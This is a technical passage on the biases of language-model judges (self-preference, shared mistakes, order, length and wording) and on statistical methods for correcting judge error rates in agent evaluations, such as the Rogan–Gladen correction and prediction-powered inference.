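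| Judge | Ratio for instructions such as "no commas" | Ratio for whether code passes a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.5 | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Most ratios in the first column are too uncertain to show a difference from 1, and of these four judges only Qwen's is clearly above 1. High accuracy doesn't rule out strong self-preference. In the second column, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right, but it was 20 times as likely to pass a failure in its own code as one in an unrelated model's code.

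When Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands. This suggests that the ratio isn't high only because GPT-5 writes better code, which may make its failures harder to spot. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to about 1 in the hardest band, so difficulty may explain more of its result. In the instruction-following tests, self-preference was much weaker in single verdicts than in comparisons between two outputs.

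Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200. All ten then rated the selections, with the source of each selection hidden. Self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness, but only when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With those judges included, the main analysis showed an effect of 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

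The researchers then told judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Judges scored selections with the first label about 0.4 points higher on average, whether or not the label was true. An evaluator can avoid this effect by not telling the judge who wrote a claim.

Judges' preferences therefore seem to depend more on features of the text, such as familiar phrasing, than on who wrote it. The evidence on which features matter is mixed, since Pombal and colleagues found only a weak link between self-preference and how predictable the text was to the judge.

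### When the judge and the agent share a mistake

A judge may also accept a wrong rule because the judge would have made the same mistake. In the number game, an agent could take "Mixed signs" to mean "at least one positive and at least one negative", which wrongly excludes 0, −3, −4. A judge that sees only the rule's name and reads it the same way will accept this near-miss rule, even if it doesn't know who wrote it.

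The danger is greater when the judge has only a log. In the lamp example, an agent that overlooks the weight will report that the lever alone controls the lamp. If the judge is the same model and has to suggest rival rules, it may overlook the weight too and treat the agent's rule as plausible.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often.

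The study also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially models related to it, because wrong answers they shared with the judge counted as correct. It lowered the scores of stronger models because their correct answers were marked wrong whenever the judge had made a mistake. A judge that has to work out the true rule for itself could make both errors.

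Shared mistakes may also explain part of GPT-5's result on code. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it again when judging the program. Roytburg and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by using only other models' answers that were wrong in the same way as the judge's own. The results were similar but less certain, which suggests that shared mistakes aren't the whole explanation.

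A benchmark risks self-preference when the same model plays and judges, as in the word game, or when the agent's own model writes the judge's instructions. The risk also arises when the benchmark compares models related to the judge with other agents, because bias towards the related models then affects the ranking. Giving the judge an exact definition of the true rule reduces its reliance on shared assumptions, and running the true rule and the agent's rule as programs removes the judge from the comparison.

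The usual remedy is a judge from another family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family for judging, but warns that overlapping training data may leave some bias. Among the strongest models, changing family may help very little. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly judges' errors coincide when they choose between two responses:

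| Pair of judges | Average correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 |
| Two frontier models from different providers | 0.42 |
| A frontier model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 |

The small models make different mistakes, but they also make many more. They were correct about 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the frontier judges. A small judge is therefore better suited to flagging claims for a closer look than to deciding them.

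Different types of model can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a model called Jev that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the errors where Jev was most confident, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may reflect conventions that the human raters followed but the judges never saw.

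### One rule stated four ways

A judge's verdict should depend on what a claim means, not on how it is worded. Suppose the true rule is again "never decreasing", so 3, 3, 5 fits.

| Stated rule | What changes | What a sound judge does |
|---|---|---|
| No number is smaller than the one before it. | nothing; this is the plain version | accepts it |
| `a <= b <= c` | code instead of prose | accepts it |
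| After exhaustive testing, I am certain that the sequence is monotonically non-decreasing. | length, jargon and confidence | accepts it, but gives no credit for the certainty |
| The numbers are in increasing order. | it is unclear whether ties fit | reports the ambiguity and names 3, 3, 5 as the deciding case |

If the evaluator can't ask the agent what the fourth claim means, the guidance should specify how to treat ambiguous claims, as the machine game's prompt did. Otherwise, two judges could reasonably disagree about this claim, more because of a gap in the guidance than because of a fault in either judge.

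The claim "each number is larger than the one before it" is worded very similarly to the first row, but a sound judge rejects it because it excludes ties. A test of wording needs wrong claims as well as correct ones, because a judge that accepts everything will never change its verdict when someone rewords a claim.

Weaker judges can struggle with unusual wording. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared a small Qwen judge with one about 60 times its size. Their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average, but when they disagreed, the small judge was usually stricter and tended to mark correct answers wrong if the rewording wasn't obvious. Such a judge could mark down an agent that writes correct rules in code or technical language.

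None of these studies varied only the confidence or only the jargon of a claim, so the size of each effect is unknown. An evaluator can still reduce both effects by asking for one short sentence in a fixed format, as in the number game.

### Changing the judge's prompt

Some changes to the judge's prompt should alter its verdicts. A judge told to "require complete agreement" should reject more claims than one told to "accept near misses". A finer scale should also change the scores, though better claims should still score at least as high as worse ones. But two prompts that set the same standard in different words should produce the same verdicts.

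*JudgeSense* (2026) tested how sensitive 25 judges were to prompt wording on four tasks. It measured how often each judge gave the same verdict when its prompt was reworded, and subtracted how often the judge gave the same verdict when the identical prompt was repeated. Judges change some verdicts at random, and without the subtraction those changes would look like effects of the wording.

Rewording reduced agreement in almost every case. Nearly every judge lost the most agreement when rating coherence, which is much vaguer than whether two rules cover the same cases. A precise question about rules may therefore be less sensitive to wording, but the evaluator should check this.

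In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model judge scores the same answer with five similar prompts. A model then reads one of the prompts and predicts whether that prompt's score would match at least three of the five. For claims that an agent has learned a rule, an evaluator can instead run all five prompts on a labelled sample and see which claims get different verdicts.

### Order and length

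When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its choice. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. Reversing the order changed 32% of the verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest judge, and 12% to 15% of those from the stronger MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B chose the right answer only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

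Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues ran judges several times on identical items and measured how well the verdicts agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992, among the best results, but it favoured one position about 69% of the time across both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position equally often. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and had a milder version of the same bias.

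On the harder JudgeBench items, reversing the order changed 37% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts but only 2% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The strongest judges can therefore be nearly free of this bias even on difficult items.

The two studies seem to disagree about length, but they measured it very differently.

| | Yang, Hou and Yang | Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 419 pairs designed to mislead | 2,391 pairs from a general benchmark, MT-Bench |
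| How length varied | the researchers added the same harmless padding each time | the answers already differed in length |
| What they measured | bias when one answer had padding | correlation between the difference in length and the verdict |
| Result | 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, about 0.13 for MiniMax | below 0.011 for all 21 judges |

Padding an answer changes its length but not its content, so it tests for length bias more directly than a correlation across natural answers, which mixes the effects of length and quality. For example, if longer answers were slightly worse on average, a judge that favoured length but was otherwise accurate could show no correlation between length and score.

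The correlations are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, but all 21 judges were below 0.011. The way the study combined the two orders might be hiding an effect. Norman and colleagues also warn against applying the result to other prompts and tasks. An evaluator should therefore run a padding test before assuming a judge ignores length.

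Bias towards the first or second answer can't arise when a model judges a single claim. Padding might still sway the verdict, but neither study measured that. Self-preference, authorship labels and the wording of the prompt can all affect verdicts on single claims.

A judge that compares a stated rule with the true rule may also be sensitive to which one it reads first. Whether two rules are equivalent doesn't depend on their order, so swapping them in the prompt should not change the verdict, and the evaluator can check this without human labels. This check works only if the prompt asks whether the rules are equivalent, because the correct answer to a question like "is this rule broader than that one?" can change when the rules are swapped.

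### Tests to run

There is no agreed threshold for these errors, so the ones below are rules of thumb. The 2-point margin follows the one *JudgeSense* set in advance.

| Test | What to do | When to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Send each prompt three times with caching turned off. | More than 2% of claims get different verdicts. |
| Paraphrase set | Write five versions of each correct rule and each near miss, keeping the meaning fixed. | Verdicts change at least 2 points more often than in repeated runs. |
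| Prompt rewording and swapped rules | Reword the instructions, then separately swap the true and stated rules. | As for paraphrases. |
| Swapped authorship | Label the same claims as the judge's own, then as another model's. | Acceptance differs by more than 2 points. |
| Judge from another family | Have both judges assess wrong claims from both families. | The agents change places, or the family effect is as large as the gap between their scores. |

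These tests need many claims. If a change alters 2% of verdicts, a test on 500 claims should show about ten altered verdicts, give or take three. A test on 50 claims would show none more than a third of the time. If the gap between two agents is under 2 points, the margin should be tighter.

For the last test, suppose two agents, one from family A and one from family B, each state 100 wrong rules, and a judge from each family assesses all 200.

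| | Accepts wrong rules by agent A | Accepts wrong rules by agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 12 | 6 |
| Judge B | 7 | 9 |

Judge A accepts 5 more of agent A's wrong rules than judge B does, and judge B accepts 3 more of agent B's than judge A does. The family effect is therefore 8 points in total, or an average of 4 per family. Comparing judges on the same claims controls for one agent's mistakes being harder to spot, and adding the two differences controls for one judge being more lenient overall.

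With 100 rules from each agent, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 5.6 points if the verdicts vary independently, so it could easily be due to chance. The standard error would fall to about 2.8 points with 400 rules from each agent, and the same difference would then be unlikely to be due to chance.

If the effect holds up, the evaluator can check how judge A treats wrong rules that both agents stated. If judge A accepts such a rule from both agents, it probably makes the same mistake they do, but if it accepts the rule only in agent A's words, it is probably reacting to the wording.

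## Measuring a judge's errors and correcting for them

An evaluator can estimate how often a judge errs by labelling a sample of claims and comparing the labels with the judge's verdicts. Correcting for these errors gives a better estimate of how many claims are correct, although it doesn't show which ones. Epidemiologists can use the same method to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

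The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw claims at random from every agent under test, add extra likely near misses, and record each claim's chance of selection.
2. Have people or code label each claim as correct or wrong without seeing the verdict.
3. Run the judge on the labelled claims, with the same prompt and settings as in the main run, and calculate its sensitivity and specificity.
4. Use those two rates to correct the share of claims that the judge accepted in the main run.
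5. Report an interval that reflects the limited size of both the main run and the labelled sample.
6. Repeat the procedure when the judge, the prompt or the agent changes.

### Building the calibration set

The labelled claims form the calibration set. A random sample of claims shows which mistakes an agent actually makes, but it may contain few near-miss rules. One way to find more is to label a larger fraction of the claims that share key words with the true rule than of the rest.

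The evaluator then has to undo the over-sampling. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 claims share key words with the true rule. The evaluator labels 50 of these, so each stands for 2 claims, and 50 of the other 900, so each stands for 18. The judge accepts 12 of the 30 wrong claims in the first group and 1 of the 50 wrong claims in the second. A plain count puts the false acceptance rate at 13 in 80, or 16%. The weighted rate is much lower:

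$$\frac{12 \times 2 + 1 \times 18}{30 \times 2 + 50 \times 18} = \frac{42}{960} \approx 4.4\%$$

The weighted rate is the right one for correcting this agent's total, but it is fragile because a single accepted claim contributes 18 of the 42. Choi, Kuai and colleagues found a similar problem in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026). They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test by the model's stated confidence and simulated labelling 200 of them. Taking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points in the model's estimated accuracy, compared with 2.5 points when the numbers were proportional to group size. Extra near misses show how the judge handles them, but they should be added to a random sample that is already a good size.

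Intuition is also an unreliable guide to which near misses are hard for a judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found only a weak correlation (0.28) between how hard summaries were for people to rate and how hard they were for models.

Labelling mistakes matter most when the judge is good. Suppose 5 of 100 claims labelled "wrong" are really correct, and the judge has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It will accept nearly all of those 5, so its measured false acceptance rate will be about 9.5% instead of the true 5%. If the rules are simple enough, running both as programs avoids most of these mistakes.

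Some reliability statistics need no labels, but they can't replace a calibration set. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. The common statistic KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct labels. It mostly reflected how much the answers differed from one another, so it didn't reveal the judge's errors. Comparing the verdicts with the labels showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

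The judge's errors also clustered by question, so Zhu calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions. The interval for the 10.4% ran from 5.5% to 15.5%, whereas treating the roughly 800 missing items as independent would have given about 8% to 13%. In the number game, errors probably cluster by hidden rule, because all verdicts on a rule use the same guidance and agents often repeat themselves within a game. The evaluator should resample whole rules, keeping each rule's games together. With only 16 rules, the interval will be rough.

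### Correcting the share of accepted claims

Let θ be the share of claims that are correct, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge accepts a share q₁ of the correct claims and 1 − q₀ of the wrong ones, so the total share it accepts is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + \theta\,(q_1 + q_0 - 1)$$

Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

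Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges.

For example, suppose a judge accepts 60% of claims and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The corrected share of correct claims is then θ = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%, so the raw figure was about 14 points too high. This judge overstates the share of correct claims when the true share is below about 86%. Above that, it understates the share because false rejections outnumber false acceptances.

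The denominator, q₁ + q₀ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong claims equally often. When J is 0, the verdicts carry no information about θ. When J is small, the formula magnifies every error in the measured rates.

The formula can also give an impossible estimate, such as −3% if the same judge accepted only 28% of claims. Lee and colleagues replace negative estimates with 0. An estimate far below zero suggests that the judge's specificity in the main run is higher than the value measured on the calibration set.

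The correction should apply to the figure the evaluator reports. Jhaveri and colleagues report the share of games solved, and a game counts as solved once the judge accepts one announcement. Correcting that share requires a calibration set of whole games, because the error rates for single announcements don't show how often the judge credits an unsolved game.

### The interval and which labels to collect

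Three of the numbers in the formula are estimates: the share accepted, the sensitivity and the specificity. The delta method approximates how much a small error in each would move the result, then adds the effects. With n judged claims, m₁ labelled correct claims and m₀ labelled wrong ones, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

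The margin of a 95% interval is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. With 500 judged claims and 100 calibration claims of each label, the example gives an interval of about 36% to 57%. Ignoring the judge's errors would give an interval of 56% to 64%, which does not contain the corrected estimate.

Lee and colleagues recommend a small adjustment that works better when there are few labels. They add one accepted and one rejected claim to each label's counts, make a similar change to the main run, and shift the interval's centre slightly. Here this gives an interval of about 35% to 56%. In their simulations with a similar judge, the adjusted interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, as it should, while the uncorrected interval almost never did.

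In the example, uncertainty about specificity accounts for half of the variance, and uncertainty about sensitivity for less than a tenth. Labelling more wrong claims is therefore more useful than labelling more correct ones:

| What the evaluator has | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 500 judged claims, 100 labelled correct, 100 labelled wrong | ±10.4 |
| the same, plus 100 more labelled correct claims | ±10.2 |
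| the same, plus 500 more judged claims | ±9.3 |
| the same, plus 100 more labelled wrong claims | ±9.0 |
| the same, plus an unlimited number of judged claims | ±8.0 |

For a fixed number of labels, the best ratio of wrong to correct claims is

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\sqrt{\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{q_1(1-q_1)}}$$

This ratio is about 2.5 in the example, or 142 wrong claims and 58 correct ones out of 200. The evaluator doesn't know these rates in advance, so Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten claims of each kind. They then use a simpler formula that assumes both rates are close to 1. It gives a ratio of 1.6 here, which widens the margin only from ±9.9 points to ±10.0.

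Choi and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether a claim is correct until someone has labelled it. If one claim in ten is correct, finding 58 correct ones takes about 580 labels. An evaluator can write correct paraphrases instead, but their tidier wording may make the judge's sensitivity look too high.

### What a single acceptance is worth

In the example, the judge accepts 300 of the 500 claims. About 219 of these are correct and 81 are wrong, and the correction can't say which are which. The probability that an accepted claim is correct is

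$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\theta q_1}{\theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)}$$

This comes to 73%, but it depends heavily on how many claims were correct to begin with:

| Share of all claims that are correct | An accepted claim is correct | A rejected claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 1% |
| 46% | 73% | 6% |
| 90% | 97% | 39% |

The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row. If only one claim in ten is correct, the judge would need a specificity of almost 99% for an accepted claim to be 90% likely to be correct.

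A second check on the accepted claims is usually easier to arrange. Suppose a held-out test passes every correct claim and rejects nine in ten of the wrong claims the judge accepted. A claim that passes both is then 78% likely to be correct, up from 26% with the judge alone.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the calibration set only to estimate the judge's error rates. If that set is a random sample of the agent's claims, its labels also give a direct estimate of the share of claims that are correct, which the correction doesn't use.

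To estimate the share of correct claims, prediction-powered inference takes the judge's acceptance rate on the unlabelled claims and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated that share in the labelled sample. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of the unlabelled claims. In a random sample of 200 labelled claims, it accepts 122, but only 93 of the 200 are correct. It overstated the share by 29 in 200, or 14.5 points, so the estimated share of correct claims is 45.5%.

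A tuned version gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

$$\hat\theta = \text{share correct in the labelled sample} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{unlabelled}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

The two p̂ terms are the judge's acceptance rates on the two sets. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the labels, and if λ is 1, it is the basic version. The best λ is smaller when the judge's verdicts are less closely related to the labels.

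With the running example's rates, 500 unlabelled claims and 200 randomly chosen labelled ones, the margins are:

| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±10.2 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±7.1 |
| Labels alone, without the judge | ±6.9 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±5.7 |

An evaluator with this judge would do better to ignore it than to use the Rogan–Gladen correction. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that if the labelled claims are a random sample, even basic prediction-powered inference has a lower variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction, for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also used 40 to 50 labels to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot's answer to another's. Tuned prediction-powered inference gave intervals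 27 to 30 points wide on average, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost useless.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is better when the share of correct claims in the labelled set differs from the share among the agent's claims. Suppose the labelled set has 100 correct and 100 wrong claims, but only 10% of the agent's claims are correct. The judge accepts 125 of the 200 labelled claims, which overstates the share of correct claims by 12.5 points. It accepts 36.5% of the agent's claims. Subtracting 12.5 points from that gives 24%, still well above the true 10%.

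| Method | Estimate when 10% are correct |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 10% |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 24% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | about 37% |

The tuned version does worst because it relies more on the labelled set, where half the claims are correct. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports the same trade-off for its own method, which uses a judge's graded scores. That method gave intervals nine times narrower than the Rogan–Gladen correction's when the two sets matched, but its bias reached 14 points when they didn't. The Rogan–Gladen correction's bias stayed within 1 point on average.

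Tuned prediction-powered inference is therefore the right method for a random sample of the agent's own claims. It also suits a sample whose claims were selected with known probabilities, once the evaluator has weighted them accordingly. The Rogan–Gladen correction is the right method for a set of claims that were invented or left over from an earlier study.

### When error rates don't carry over

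The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the share of correct claims to change between the calibration set and the main run, but it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A different mix of near misses breaks this assumption, even if the judge and the prompt haven't changed.

Suppose a judge rejects 95% of wrong claims that are unrelated to the true rule but only 45% of near misses. In the calibration set, half of the wrong claims are near misses, so its measured specificity is 70%. The evaluator uses that figure to correct the scores of three agents, each of which is right 40% of the time:

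| Share of the agent's wrong claims that are near misses | Real specificity | Claims accepted | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 44% | 22% |
| 50% | 70% | 56% | 40% |
| 80% | 55% | 65% | 54% |

The agents are equally good, but their raw scores differ by 21 points. The correction divides by J, which is 0.65 here, so it widens this false difference to 32 points. A newer agent that makes fewer wild guesses and more near misses would seem to have learned more rules even if it hadn't.

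*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case that is even worse. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. Mistral Large judged the answers, with a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's and 0.38 on Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
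| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong conclusion look even more certain. Prediction-powered inference got the direction of the difference right, but its interval still did not contain the true value.

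Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the same error rates shouldn't be used to correct both models' scores. Sharing error rates may be unsafe even when the interval includes zero. On a set of maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

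Small samples make this check weak. With 100 wrong claims from each agent, a fall in specificity from 70% to 55% is only about 2.2 standard errors, so an evaluator could easily miss it. J also stays the same if sensitivity rises and specificity falls by the same amount, so it helps to compare the two rates separately as well.

The safest remedy is to label a random sample of each agent's claims and use only that agent's labels to correct its score. If there aren't enough labels for this, Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the claims by a visible feature such as length, correcting each group separately, and combining the results. For learning claims, the hidden rule would be a sensible feature. But the evaluator can't divide unlabelled claims into near misses and unrelated ones, because that requires knowing which are wrong.

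The judge's error rates also need to be measured again when its prompt changes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports high error rates from the same models under one version of the judge's prompt, which represents cases where no reference answer is available. Error rates measured with the true rule in the prompt are therefore a poor guide to those of a judge that sees only the log. The evaluator can keep the labels and rerun the judge on the same cases when only the judge or its prompt changes, but needs new labels when the agent changes.

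### Error rates known only within bounds

Sometimes an evaluator can give only a range for each error rate. If sensitivity is between 0.90 and 0.98 and specificity is between 0.60 and 0.80, an acceptance rate of 60% could mean that from 34% to 57% of claims are correct. The evaluator finds these limits by putting the four combinations of extreme values into the formula. These limits don't include sampling error, so the full range of uncertainty is wider.

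*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) turns such ranges into a single estimate. It finds the values of θ, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable, while keeping sensitivity and specificity within their ranges. This prevents a small labelled sample from producing an implausible estimate of the judge's accuracy.

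Each range is calculated from the labelled claims themselves and has a 75% probability of containing the real rate. The ranges narrow as the evaluator adds labels. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with earlier methods. Applying the method separately to groups of verdicts with different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. The typical error, measured as the square root of that average, fell by up to about 5% and 16% respectively.

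A range that excludes the real rate introduces a bias, and if the range is fixed, judging more claims won't remove that bias. When few claims are correct, the range for false acceptance matters most. Shen and colleagues show that the bias from a small error in each rate depends on the ratio of correct to wrong claims. If one claim in ten is correct, an error of one percentage point in the false acceptance rate causes nine times as much bias as the same error in sensitivity.

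### A statistical model of the graders

With several judges, agents and human graders, separate error rates for every combination soon become hard to estimate. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, analyse all the scores in one Bayesian model. For yes-or-no verdicts on learning claims, a model of this kind could be

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \text{baseline} + \text{grader} + \text{agent} + \text{rule} + \text{grader} \times \text{agent}$$

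The grader term shows how lenient each judge or person is, and the agent term shows how well each agent does after adjusting for that leniency. The rule term accounts for some hidden rules being easier to find. The last term shows whether a grader favours a particular agent, so it can reveal self-preference. The model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term.

The model can also treat human graders as one group and model judges as another. Each grader's estimate then moves part of the way towards the group's average, and moves further when that grader has labelled few claims. This is useful when several colleagues have each labelled only a few dozen claims.

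The model can also help explain low agreement. In the paper's example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which means the graders agreed less than expected by chance. Most of the disagreement came from the people consistently giving higher scores than the language models, and removing each grader's average leniency raised alpha substantially. Changing the judge's instructions might fix a consistent difference like this, but it wouldn't fix disagreement caused by inconsistent grading.

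The examples in Dubois and colleagues all use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how well it performs on real judges. The grader term also measures leniency relative to other graders, whose judgments may be wrong too. To measure false acceptance, an evaluator would have to add each claim's trusted label to the statistical model and let each grader's leniency differ between correct and wrong claims.

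### How many labels a judge can save

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on all of these savings. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, however many claims the judge assesses.

The reason is that verdicts help only as far as they predict the labels. Let ρ be the correlation between the two. Judging more claims can remove at most a share ρ² of the uncertainty, and only more labels can reduce the rest. The largest possible saving is therefore a factor of

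$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose an agent makes 100 claims and 90 are correct. A judge that is also 90% accurate makes 10 mistakes. At best, it rejects all 10 wrong claims along with 10 correct ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. Then ρ² is 0.44 and the saving is a factor of 1.8. If its 10 mistakes are instead to accept the wrong claims, it accepts every claim and there is no saving. As the agent and the judge both improve, ρ² in the best case approaches one half, which gives the factor of two.

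For learning claims, the limit therefore applies to any judge that is no more accurate than accepting every claim or, when most claims are wrong, rejecting every claim. The next table shows the largest possible saving for different judges.

| Share of claims that are correct | Sensitivity | Specificity | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 70% | 1.2 times |
| 46% | 95% | 70% | 1.8 times |
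| 46% | 98% | 99% | about 17 times |

The last row shows that the limit is no obstacle when judging is much easier than the agent's task. Comparing a stated rule with the true rule is often easier than discovering it, so a judge with a clear definition of the true rule may save many labels, but one that has to work out the rule from a log has a task closer to the agent's own and will probably save far fewer.

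In tests by Dorner and colleagues on general-knowledge questions and chatbot answers, the saving in labels stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Results with newer models are also discouraging. Choi and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Using the judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction needed fewer labels than direct labelling in only 6 pairs on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as direct labelling.

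Tuned prediction-powered inference would have done better in many of those pairs, because it can give a poor judge little or no weight. But it can't extract information that the verdicts don't contain. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings and found that the scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the ratings. Using those scores could narrow the margin of error by at most about 4%, the same improvement as collecting 9% more ratings.

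## What goes wrong when the judge is the only check

An audit usually measures how often a judge is right about single claims. Evaluators then use the judge's verdicts in other ways, such as deciding whether any of an agent's many guesses was right, picking the best of several claims, or training the agent. A judge that passed its audit can still give misleading results in each of these uses, because false acceptances have a larger effect there than in the audit.

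### One acceptance out of many guesses

In the number game, a game counts as solved if the judge accepts any of the agent's guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about how many guesses a game has. Their training data has 45 tests per game, and every test follows a guess, so each game has 45 guesses. But in a smaller experiment they count guesses and tests as separate turns, so 5 guesses and 4 tests make 9 turns. Counted that way, a 45-turn game would have only 23 guesses. With a 1% false acceptance rate and independent guesses, an agent that never finds the rule would then get credit for 21% of its games, rather than the 36% calculated earlier for 45 guesses.

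Real guesses aren't independent, because agents repeat themselves. Jhaveri and colleagues had Qwen3-8B regenerate each of 100 announcements ten times from its original history. On average, 82% of the new versions agreed with the original. The agents also never learn the judge's verdicts, so they can't search for a wording that passes.

A judge's errors can also cluster, as in the science-answer test by Zhu, where 5 of the 130 checklist items produced 25 of the 85 errors. If a judge is similarly prone to accepting one near-miss rule, an agent that settles on that rule will get credit for it, whether it states the rule once or many times. At 1% per guess, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 45 guesses is therefore between 1%, if the judge accepts or rejects all the guesses together, and 36%, if its errors are independent. The chance depends mostly on how many different wrong rules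 the agent states.

Auditing individual announcements can hide how many games the judge wrongly counts as solved. Games continue after the agent finds the rule, so a solved game can add dozens of correct acceptances, while a wrongly credited game may add only one. Suppose an agent plays 80 games, finds the rule in 20, and announces it 30 times in each of those. The judge accepts all 600 correct announcements, plus one wrong guess in each of 12 other games. Only about 2% of its acceptances are wrong, but 12 of the 32 games it counts as solved were not solved.

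False acceptances inflate weak agents' scores the most. The next table assumes 45 independent guesses per game and a judge that accepts 95% of correct guesses and 1% of wrong ones.

| Chance that each guess is right | Games credited | Chance that the first accepted guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | nearly all | 96% |
| 2% | 73% | 66% |
| 0.2% | 42% | 16% |

The agent in the last row states the right rule in only about 9% of its games. Allowing more guesses would raise the figure in the middle column but leave the one in the last column unchanged, because extra guesses only make the judge more likely to accept one.

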